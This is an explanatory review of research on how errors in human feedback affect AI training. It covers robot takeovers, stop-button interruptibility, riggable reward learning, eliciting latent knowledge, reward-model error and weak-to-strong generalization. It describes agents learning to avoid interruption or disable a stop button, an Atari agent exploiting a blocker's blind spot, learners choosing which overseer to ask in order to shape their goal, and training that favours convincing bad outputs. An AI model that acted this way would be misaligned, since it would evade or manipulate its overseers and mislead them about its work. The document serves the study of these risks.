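People's scores may look careless partly because their standards shift. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed real-time scores from 50 people who had each watched agents learn three video games for 5 or 10 minutes per game. They used an image model to map short clips, placing similar ones close together. Most evaluators had given neighbouring clips very different scores. One evaluator had also given very different scores to clips from different times that looked nearly identical.

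The map is only a rough guide to similarity, and each clip contains only three images. Two clips may look the same even though the agent was exploring sensibly in one and had been stuck for a minute in the other. Even then, a reward model given only the clips has to predict different scores from nearly the same input.

Ji and Chen therefore converted the scores into comparisons. They took ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and compared every pair, for 45 comparisons in all. They counted a pair as a tie if the scores differed by less than 5 percent of the range. If a person's standards change slowly, two clips a few seconds apart are judged by almost the same standards. An exploring agent might score 0.6 early in training and −0.2 later, while an idle one scores 0.1 and then −0.7. A model trained on the raw scores could learn that exploring late is worse than idling early, but exploring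 ranks higher in the comparisons at both times.

To test the reward models, the agents continued to train after the people had left. With the 15 evaluators who had scored highest on cognitive tests, models trained on comparisons produced better agents than models trained on raw scores in all three games. With all 50 evaluators, the comparison method did slightly worse in one game, a treasure hunt. Converting the scores to comparisons reduced the effect of drift but could not make up for poor feedback.

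Ji and Chen got the best results with both groups by combining the evaluators' judgments. They trained a separate reward model for each evaluator, had all 50 models vote on each pair of clips, and trained a final model on the vote shares. In the two harder games, this method even beat an expert-written reward based on distance and the area explored. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but it would keep a bias that most of the evaluators share.

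People also disagree about what a score should measure. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to rate a robot's attempts to find three matching cards. Seven gave partial credit only for attempts that nearly satisfied the rules, nine only for attempts that included some of the right cards, and 20 for both. These are all reasonable ways to mark a wrong answer, but when the researchers simulated each person's marking on many more examples, some strategies trained a significantly better model than others. Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference.

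In *CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 46 people rated robots that were assembling parts or preparing coffee. Their ratings had the right sign (positive, neutral or negative) 52 percent of the time on average, and the best rater reached 74.5 percent. These figures are uncertain because the ratings were checked against a reward function estimated from expert demonstrations, and a rater may have had good reason to disagree with it.

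### Robots trained with takeovers

Despite these problems, some of the most capable robot policies have learned from human corrections. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches a real robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck. The robot learned tasks such as precision assembly and two-armed manipulation in 1 to 2.5 hours each, with near-perfect success rates. On average, its policies succeeded about twice as often as those trained by imitation, and finished 1.8 times faster.

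HIL-SERL treats the operator's actions as experience, like the robot's own attempts, rather than as correct answers. A classifier gives a reward only when camera images show that the task is complete, so RL can favour a quicker way the robot finds over an operator's clumsy correction. Luo and colleagues advise operators against long takeovers that carry the robot all the way to success. Early in training, these make the system overestimate how well it will do from the situations before the takeover, which can make learning unstable.

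In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported similar gains with Recap, a method for training large robot models on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert takeovers. Its robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A second network estimates how likely the robot is to succeed from each situation, and the policy learns which actions raised that likelihood and which lowered it.

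Systems that copy corrections without checking them against the outcome have less impressive results. The plug-inserting robot that Guo and colleagues trained on an operator's corrections improved a great deal but still failed nearly half the time. The tasks and robots differ too much for a direct comparison, but HIL-SERL's reward for finishing the job lets it detect bad corrections, which DAgger and HG-DAgger have no way to do. Recap is only partly protected, because it labels every expert correction as a good action, whatever the second network estimates.

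## Can correction teach a learner to avoid or steer its overseers?

A robot usually loses reward when an operator stops it, so if it learns from reward, it may come to avoid whatever made the operator step in. This is often what the operator wants, but the robot may also learn to stay out of the operator's reach, or to influence what people tell it to do, if that earns more reward than doing the task well. Most work on this problem is theoretical, and it is better at showing when such an incentive exists than how strongly a real system would respond.

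### Stopping a robot in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. Its designers want it to work outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Working outside therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator's interruptions added this failure, because the same robot with the same reward would have learned to work outside if nobody had stopped it.

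Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard RL algorithms, both estimate the total reward that will follow each action. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target: reward + γ × estimate for the best next action

Sarsa target: reward + γ × estimate for the next action the robot actually takes

In this example the discount factor γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. Going outside earns no reward itself. The next action is either carrying a box, worth 1, or shutting down because the operator pressed the button, worth 0. Sarsa averages the two and values going outside at 0.5, so its robot stays in. Q-learning counts only the better action and values going outside at 1, however often it rains. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy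 instead of the one the operator forced on it.

The result depends on how the system records an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong treat the button as changing the robot's own action to "shut down". If the system instead recorded that the robot had tried to carry a box and earned nothing, the interruption would look like part of the task, and Q-learning would also settle on 0.5.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the learner can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible accidents, which are a main reason for having a stop button. The learner also has to keep trying every action, so the button cannot work every time at first. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button fails with probability 1/√n on the learner's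 nth visit to a situation, which is 10 percent on the hundredth visit and 1 percent on the ten-thousandth.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is already correct. If it isn't, an indifferent learner has a serious drawback, because it learns nothing from being stopped. Many robotics researchers want robots to learn from being stopped. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward whenever an operator steps in. This works well if the robot can avoid takeovers only by doing the job properly, but it is riskier if the robot can also hide a problem or disable the button.

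*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests in simulation whether an agent learns to avoid being interrupted. The agent's route runs through a corridor where it is often stopped, but it can take a detour over a button that disables the interruptions. A safely interruptible agent should ignore the button. Q-learning meets this standard, but ordinary Sarsa and policy-gradient methods do not, although a simple modification sometimes helps. RLHF for language models normally uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, so the reassuring result for Q-learning does not cover it.

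Orseau and Armstrong also respond to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They prove that an idealised agent, which no computer could run, can learn to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment and still be indifferent to interruption. The proof shows that resistance is not inevitable, but not that the systems companies build will lack it. Operators might also want more than indifference. A robot that doesn't take interruptions into account will not put down a fragile load before a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m., and Orseau and Armstrong leave that problem open.

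### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried a form of interruption in which a person blocks an action before it takes effect. They counted one outcome in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network trained to imitate the researcher's decisions then did the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

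Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50 but did not reach zero.

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats the easy first level. An earlier version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare until, after 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker did not stop this, presumably because the screen looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate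 by a factor of 20.

The agent found its exploit by trial and error, as did the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. Agents without a blocker died at least as often, so the blocker did not add this failure, but early tests would have made it look much more reliable than it was.

Penalties without blocking did not solve the problem either. Agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate even though they received a large penalty for each one. In Pong, the trained agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, apparently because the network forgot what it had learned about catastrophes once they became rare. The blocker therefore had to stay on permanently.

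Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days. This kind of oversight therefore takes more of the person's time as the agent becomes safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which the player can walk off ledges, the watching time was estimated at a year or more.

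*UniIntervene++* replaces more of the operator's work with a second learning system, which decides when to intervene in a real robot's training, what to do and when to give back control. A person can still take over in an emergency. Because the second system keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, it might adapt to a new exploit that would defeat a fixed blocker, but it could also learn to make the wrong decisions if nobody notices the exploit.

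### Choosing which parent to ask

An operator who blocks an action doesn't change the learner's goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal from people while already acting on it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

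If both parents would give the child the same answer, asking either one only reveals a fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, because the learned goal depends only on facts that the learner can discover but not change. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", choosing whom to ask means choosing the goal. The process is then riggable, meaning that the learner's actions can change the goal it should expect to end up with.

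A learner may even pay to rig the process. Suppose asking the mother costs 1, whatever the goal.

| Choice | Value if the goal is banking | Value if the goal is medicine | Goal adopted | Reward counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better for either goal, but the learner asks the mother because it scores each choice by the goal it leads to.

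The learner may also avoid asking at all. In a small simulated world, each move subtracts 0.1 from the learner's reward, and both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the learner asks, its goal is an even mixture of banking and medicine, so walking straight to the banker's money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would make medicine its only goal, and the most it could then earn is less than 1. The learner therefore goes for the money without asking. By the parents' standard it earns −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

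These learners used Q-learning, which can be indifferent to a stop button, so its indifference does not extend to questions about the goal.

A process can be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded for a black win if it plays white and for a white win if it plays black. Each goal still has a 50 percent chance, so the process isn't riggable on average, but the program now has to lose, which is much easier.

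Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what people would have said if the learner had not acted. They compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the learner cannot change it. If someone will write it in an hour, the learner can write it itself. If the goal is what people would have written had they never switched the learner on, the learner can still write a note, but it would learn nothing about its goal from it.

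However, they concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent, but they usually involve people because they cannot specify everything beforehand.

Ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this problem because the reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains against it, and the policy gets no reward for changing how people label answers later. The incentive returns when the reward for actions that influence a person depends on that person's later judgement, as in a long conversation that the user rates at the end. The chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users are the closest example so far.

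### A model of the judge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that a system can learn what its judges believe instead of what is true. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake could look as good as one that stops a thief. But to predict the video correctly, the AI must have worked out in some form what happens to the diamond.

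They therefore want to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply answers only for cases they understand, and training on those answers could produce either of two very different reporters. One, a direct translator, would put the AI's own information into words, while the other, a human simulator, would predict what a person would conclude from the video. If all the answers people supply are correct, the two reporters agree throughout training and differ only later, when a plan becomes too complicated for people to follow.

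Predictable human errors favour the simulator. Suppose people label a million videos and get one in a thousand wrong because the footage was misleading. The direct translator disagrees with 1,000 labels, while a perfect simulator disagrees with none. Another million labels of the same quality would double the gap. Random slips would not have this effect, because neither reporter could predict them.

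Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry less about labelling errors than about the network learning the simulator even from perfect labels, which could happen if predicting people is easier than translating what the network knows. To limit the effect of labelling errors, they suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary differences in wording do not count against the translator. If a few labels determine which of the two reporters the network learns, developers might also find those labels by their unusual influence on the result, then recheck or remove them.

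Researchers have not found a training method that reliably rules this out. One approach is to add tasks that involve predicting people and penalise a reporter that makes those tasks easier. The Alignment Research Center, which produced the original report, replies in *ELK prize results* that a simulator could pass this test if it were deliberately written in a form too obscure to adapt to other tasks. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, even the obscure simulator could be simpler than a translator.

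These are worst-case arguments, made in search of a method with no plausible way to fail, and they include no estimate of how often a real network would become a human simulator. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Article review discovering latent knowledge* also questions whether an imperfect reward must produce a policy that exploits it, since training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and those may never include the exploit. This is a fair objection to treating the failure as certain, but the Road Runner agent did eventually come across a flaw in its blocker, and training then reinforced the exploit.

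In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues try to avoid relying on a judge by searching a model's internal activations for knowledge without using human labels. Labelling errors therefore cannot mislead the search directly. But a model trained on human text also represents what people believe, so the search still has to distinguish those beliefs from what the model itself treats as true.

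### The case against modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on safe AI that does not model people. Their main concern is that modelling people makes an AI's work harder to check independently. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city and reviewers like the result. If the AI has learned to predict what reviewers approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good, much as an exam score is weaker evidence of what a student knows if the student studied only past papers.

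As an invented example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. In that case, 90 percent of approved designs are good. If a system that models the reviewers gets them to approve 60 percent of its bad designs, only 60 percent of its approved designs are good. But knowing what people want should also improve the designs. If 90 percent of that system's designs were good, 93 percent of its approved designs would be good, even though reviewers still approved 60 percent of the bad ones. The argument therefore depends on whether modelling people improves the designs more than it makes review less reliable.

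Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could make an AI pursue the opposite of its goal. This would probably do less harm if the goal was solving puzzles than if it was satisfying human preferences. A system that models people well also has much of what it needs to manipulate them or predict what they will overlook.

They acknowledge that avoiding human models raises serious difficulties. A useful task is hard to specify without referring to what people want, and even a transport plan contains information about the people who will use it. Avoiding human models would also restrict oversight, because a system that learns from people checking its reasoning will learn something about those people. Developers could perhaps avoid human models in a system trained only in an artificial world, but not in a language model trained on human writing. Leaving people out of the model also doesn't fully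 protect developers' checks on its designs, because if they keep rebuilding the system until its designs look good to them, they are still selecting for designs that fool them, though more slowly.

Copying people may be safer than seeking their approval. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that imitates a demonstrator and asks for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. They prove that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator is in control remain unlikely when the imitator is in control. If a person would almost never sabotage a safety check, the imitator should almost never do so either. The proof assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the demonstrator correctly, and the method is not practical for large systems. The proof also covers only imitation, not the RL stage of RLHF, which can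 make a rare behaviour common.

### When human judgement itself fails

An imitator or a reward model cannot be a better guide than the people it learns from. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai points out that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and sees no reason why human values should be different. An AI that sincerely tried to help could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer entertainment they could not resist. While searching for what people like most, it might in effect search for situations where their judgement fails. It could also produce moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

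People can resist some of this by checking their intuitions and explicit reasoning against each other. This works less well when both are wrong in the same direction, which may happen when flattering advice seems objective.

Dai's second problem is deliberate manipulation. An AI that tries to change someone's values can easily measure its success by checking whether the person accepts the new values or acts on them. It is harder for an AI to protect the person, because it has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that.

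Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest a partial answer. An AI could consider many possible futures that look equally good to a person today, and ask what the person would come to value in each. One version of the person might want a world full of paperclips after seeing a particular advertisement. If nearly all the other versions think this is a terrible idea, the AI should distrust the first version's judgment, even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked.

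This test can also reject good judgement when that judgement depends on unusual conditions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine that people slowly lose their reason in most possible atmospheres but not in the one they normally breathe. The majority verdict would then come from people who were no longer thinking clearly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore also want the AI to favour conditions close to those people are adapted to, and to act cautiously when it cannot tell which changes would matter.

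## How accurate must human input be for training on it to be safe?

A reward model can learn well from comparisons even when a quarter of the labels are random, but a mistake that affects one answer in a thousand can ruin a policy if training rewards it strongly enough. No single accuracy figure therefore guarantees safety. Safety depends more on which errors people make and how much training amplifies them.

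### Telling a mistake from a preference

To measure someone's errors, we need to know what they were trying to do. If a man loses a game of chess, we can't tell from his moves alone whether he played badly or lost on purpose.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It models a person's behaviour as p(R), where the reward function R is what the person wants and the planner p turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from R, because a planner can be as irrational as necessary. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help.

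The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.
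- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation would also have to include the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for wine or for chocolate. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the realistic explanation gives another explanation of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

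The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, and their length depends on the programming language. But the reversal works in any language where adding two minus signs takes little code.

People still work out each other's goals every day, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are normal. RLHF relies on a similar assumption, since the Bradley-Terry model treats the answer people choose more often as the better one. To tell a shared bias from a preference, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the same judgements, such as running the code being rated.

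### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

When a system infers a reward from a person's actions, its assumptions about how people err may not need to be perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a small mistake in those assumptions affects the inferred reward.

Their first result is that if actions vary continuously, as in steering, then for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes, but whose reward the system gets badly wrong.

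In their example, actions range from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ determines whether the person prefers low or high ones. The person behaves as the system assumes unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, they are a billion times more likely than the system assumes to choose an action in a tiny window around the one it happened to observe. If the window is a trillionth wide, this affects only about one in a thousand of their choices. But if the observed action was 0.9, the system infers a high θ, although a person with θ near zero was far more likely to choose that action.

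No real person is likely to have a quirk that coincides exactly with the recorded data, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. Their second result excludes such cases:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

The constant c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. If c is positive (a condition called strong log-concavity), halving the error in the model of the person halves this limit. Roughly, the condition means that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward parameter rises, raising the parameter further cannot make it more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that a simple navigation problem violates the condition, but in their simulations of short-sighted or overconfident people, small errors in the model still led to small errors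 in the reward.

Researchers recorded ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The more closely the researchers' model matched the way these people played, the more accurately it inferred where they were trying to land.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that two rewards can be numerically close but rank every policy in opposite orders. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action differ by only 0.02, but one favours the action and the other discourages it. Measuring distance by how rewards rank policies, they conclude that very mild mistakes in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also object that nobody has shown that log-concavity normally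 holds. The first objection matters less for the spacecraft game, where the parameter is a single number giving a position on the ground, but that number is also far easier to infer than what someone wants from a chatbot.

A wrong model of how a person makes decisions can do more harm than the person's irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who goes to a small nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A system that assumes the person is roughly rational infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model reduced accuracy much more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

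People can also be wrong about the learner's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a person who prefers a risky path because they expect the trained agent to follow it perfectly. If the agent makes mistakes, training it on that preference could be disastrous, even though the path would be best for a perfect agent. In a study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences.

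### Low average error and a bad policy

Even if everyone's judgements were correct, a reward model trained on them would still make some errors. Developers usually test it on new examples similar to its training data. In a LessWrong post about their 2025 conference paper, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues ask when a low average error on such examples guarantees a good policy. They judge a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

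A low average error often guarantees little, because RL changes which outputs the policy produces. Suppose a developer accepts any reward model with an average error below 1 percent of the range of rewards. In the post's example, one form of harmful answer replaces every space with a cat emoji. If answers like this make up 0.1 percent of the data, the reward model could give them the highest reward instead of the lowest and add only 0.1 percentage points to its average error. A policy trained to maximise that reward could then choose the emoji version whenever someone asked a dangerous question.

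Adding more examples of that style would leave other styles rare. If there are 100 harmful styles that do not overlap, at least one must make up 1 percent or less of any dataset, so with a tolerance of 1 percent, no dataset can guarantee a good policy.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that a small enough average error does guarantee low regret if the data include every possible action in every situation. But the rarest case determines how small the error must be. If that case makes up a millionth of the data and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error of no more than about a ten-millionth of the range of rewards.

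Fluri and colleagues prove a similar negative result even when RLHF includes a KL penalty. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of one in a million. The ideal policy raises that probability to about one half if the answer's reward is higher than that of all the others by β × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4 when the penalty weight β is 0.1. A reward error of that size on such a rare answer would barely change the average error.

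These worst-case results prove that a low test error does not guarantee a good policy, because some reward model with the same test error leads to a bad one. They do not show that training is likely to produce that reward model. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and call their results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses. They suggest that the problem may explain why jailbreaks are so hard to eliminate, but have not shown that it does.

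A real policy may also stop training long before it reaches the ideal one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that reward errors on sufficiently improbable answers have little effect for a limited time. In policy-gradient training, an answer's effect on each update is proportional to its current probability, so a rare answer gains very little at first. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, and the answer must be rarer for the result to hold over longer training. A failure can still appear after a long delay, as when the Road Runner agent found a flaw in its blocker after 16 million frames.

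Shang and colleagues also found that some reward errors help. If a policy often gives mediocre answers and rarely gives excellent ones, an accurate reward can keep it there for a long time. Scoring the mediocre answers too low can move it on sooner, so a more accurate reward model may train a worse policy. The researchers' measures, which gave more weight to the errors they expected to do harm, usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly.

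*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that, when the data adequately cover what matters, the policy's shortfall shrinks with the square root of the amount of feedback, so four times as much feedback halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which may not describe complex human preferences.

### Does a stronger learner copy its teacher's errors?

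A capable model may already know the right answer when its teacher gives the wrong one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether training could draw on that knowledge, using a small model in place of the human teacher. The small model learned from correct labels and then labelled new examples, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

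(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But on the task closest to RLHF, predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Adding a loss term that encouraged students to trust their own confident predictions helped on the language tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

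The students did copy some errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. But larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, which suggests that those errors were hard for them to imitate.

Burns and colleagues tested this by changing the kind of error while keeping the error rate the same. Students trained on randomly flipped labels became much more accurate than the labels, but students that could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly hardly improved on the teacher. When they put the teacher's answer in the prompt, so that copying was trivial, the average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. This is a serious problem for human teachers, because language models learn from human text and may find human errors easy to imitate.

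Later theory supports the idea that a student filters errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes earlier work in which the student's improvement is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher, minus a correction term. Such results often assume that the student can represent the right answer. Researchers disagree about why students filter errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations as greater capacity, stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) and stopping training early, then studies a student with none of these advantages. However, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that too much training makes a student overfit to a weak teacher's labels.

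Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a teacher's accuracy does not determine how well its student will do. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student's error is lower when it cannot represent the largest part of the teachers' error, because that part then disappears in training.

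Comparing the teachers' answers does not reveal which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations that share the same unlabelled data and the same teachers' answers. In one, a student trained on a particular teacher's labels has a squared error 3 lower than that teacher's, and in the other its error is 1 higher. Disagreement between teachers shows how their errors differ, but not which errors they share. Correct labels can settle the question, and the number needed to choose between teachers depends more on the number of teachers than on the size of the student. These proofs cover only simple linear learners.

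Shared errors often come from a misleading pattern in the data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with such biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This could help if the student is confident for the right reasons, but it could also reinforce a bias the student has already learned.

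In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a recent Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days.

This is less reassuring about weak teachers than it looks, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how they scored against the correct answers. The best method carried over to maths and coding problems, but a developer supervising a model on tasks that nobody can check would have no such score to guide the search. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by only half a point,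 which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of the model's knowledge, and they had tried only one simple way of asking it for a preference.

### When more training makes the output worse

This example uses invented numbers to show how the kind of error and the strength of training interact. Suppose that before RLHF, 90 percent of a policy's outputs are good, 8 percent are visibly bad, and 2 percent are bad but convincing. The reward model gives good outputs a reward of 1, visibly bad outputs 0, and convincing bad outputs 1.5. The table shows the ideal RLHF policy, which weights each share by e^(pressure × reward), where pressure is 1/β.

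| Pressure | Good | Visibly bad | Bad but convincing | Total bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| 10 (β = 0.1) | 23.3% | under 0.1% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

At first, training removes visibly bad outputs faster than it adds convincing ones. Total bad output falls to a minimum of 6.25 percent at a pressure of about 1.4, then rises. Above a pressure of about 3.15, it exceeds the original 10 percent, so the human feedback has made the policy worse than it was before RLHF. A developer who tested the policy only at a pressure of 1 would see a clear improvement, and one who counted only visible failures would see improvement at every pressure. By a pressure of 4, almost all the bad output is the convincing kind, an example of deceptive inflation.

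The covariance result for sycophancy applies here too, with bad outputs in place of agreeing ones. A simple approximation gives the crossing point:

crossing pressure ≈ ln(total bad share / convincing share) / reward advantage

Both shares are measured before training, and the reward advantage is how much more reward a convincing bad output gets than a good one. The formula gives a crossing point of ln(5)/0.5, or about 3.2. Halving the reward advantage raises it to about 6.4, while halving the convincing share, with the total bad share still at 10 percent, raises it only to about 4.6. At a pressure of 10, RLHF would avoid increasing total bad output only if convincing bad outputs made up less than about one in 1,500 outputs before training. If convincing bad outputs had no reward advantage, there would be no crossing point, and total bad output would keep falling towards 2.2 percent.

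Average accuracy would be a poor warning because few random pairs contain both a convincing bad output and a good one. With an advantage of 0.5, evaluators choose the bad output in 62 percent of such pairs, but these make up only 3.6 percent of random pairs from the starting policy. A developer could learn more by collecting convincing failures and testing the evaluators on those.

The example also assumes the evaluators' judgement stays the same throughout training. If they learned to recognise convincing errors as those errors became more common, new ratings would reduce the reward advantage and move the crossing point further away. If training produced even more convincing errors, the crossing point would move closer.

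## Does helping or replacing the human reduce these failures?

Training does the most damage when evaluators overrate convincing errors, so an obvious remedy is to help evaluators spot them. Developers also replace human ratings with written rules, AI judges or automatic checks. These measures remove some mistakes, but most also introduce new ones.

### Critiques written by a model

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out faults in code. They used RLHF, so the model could have learned to make convincing complaints about code that was fine. To guard against this, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and because they knew where at least one bug was, they could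 check whether a critique had found it.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless.

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. When it wrote longer critiques, it found more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

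### Pairing people with AI

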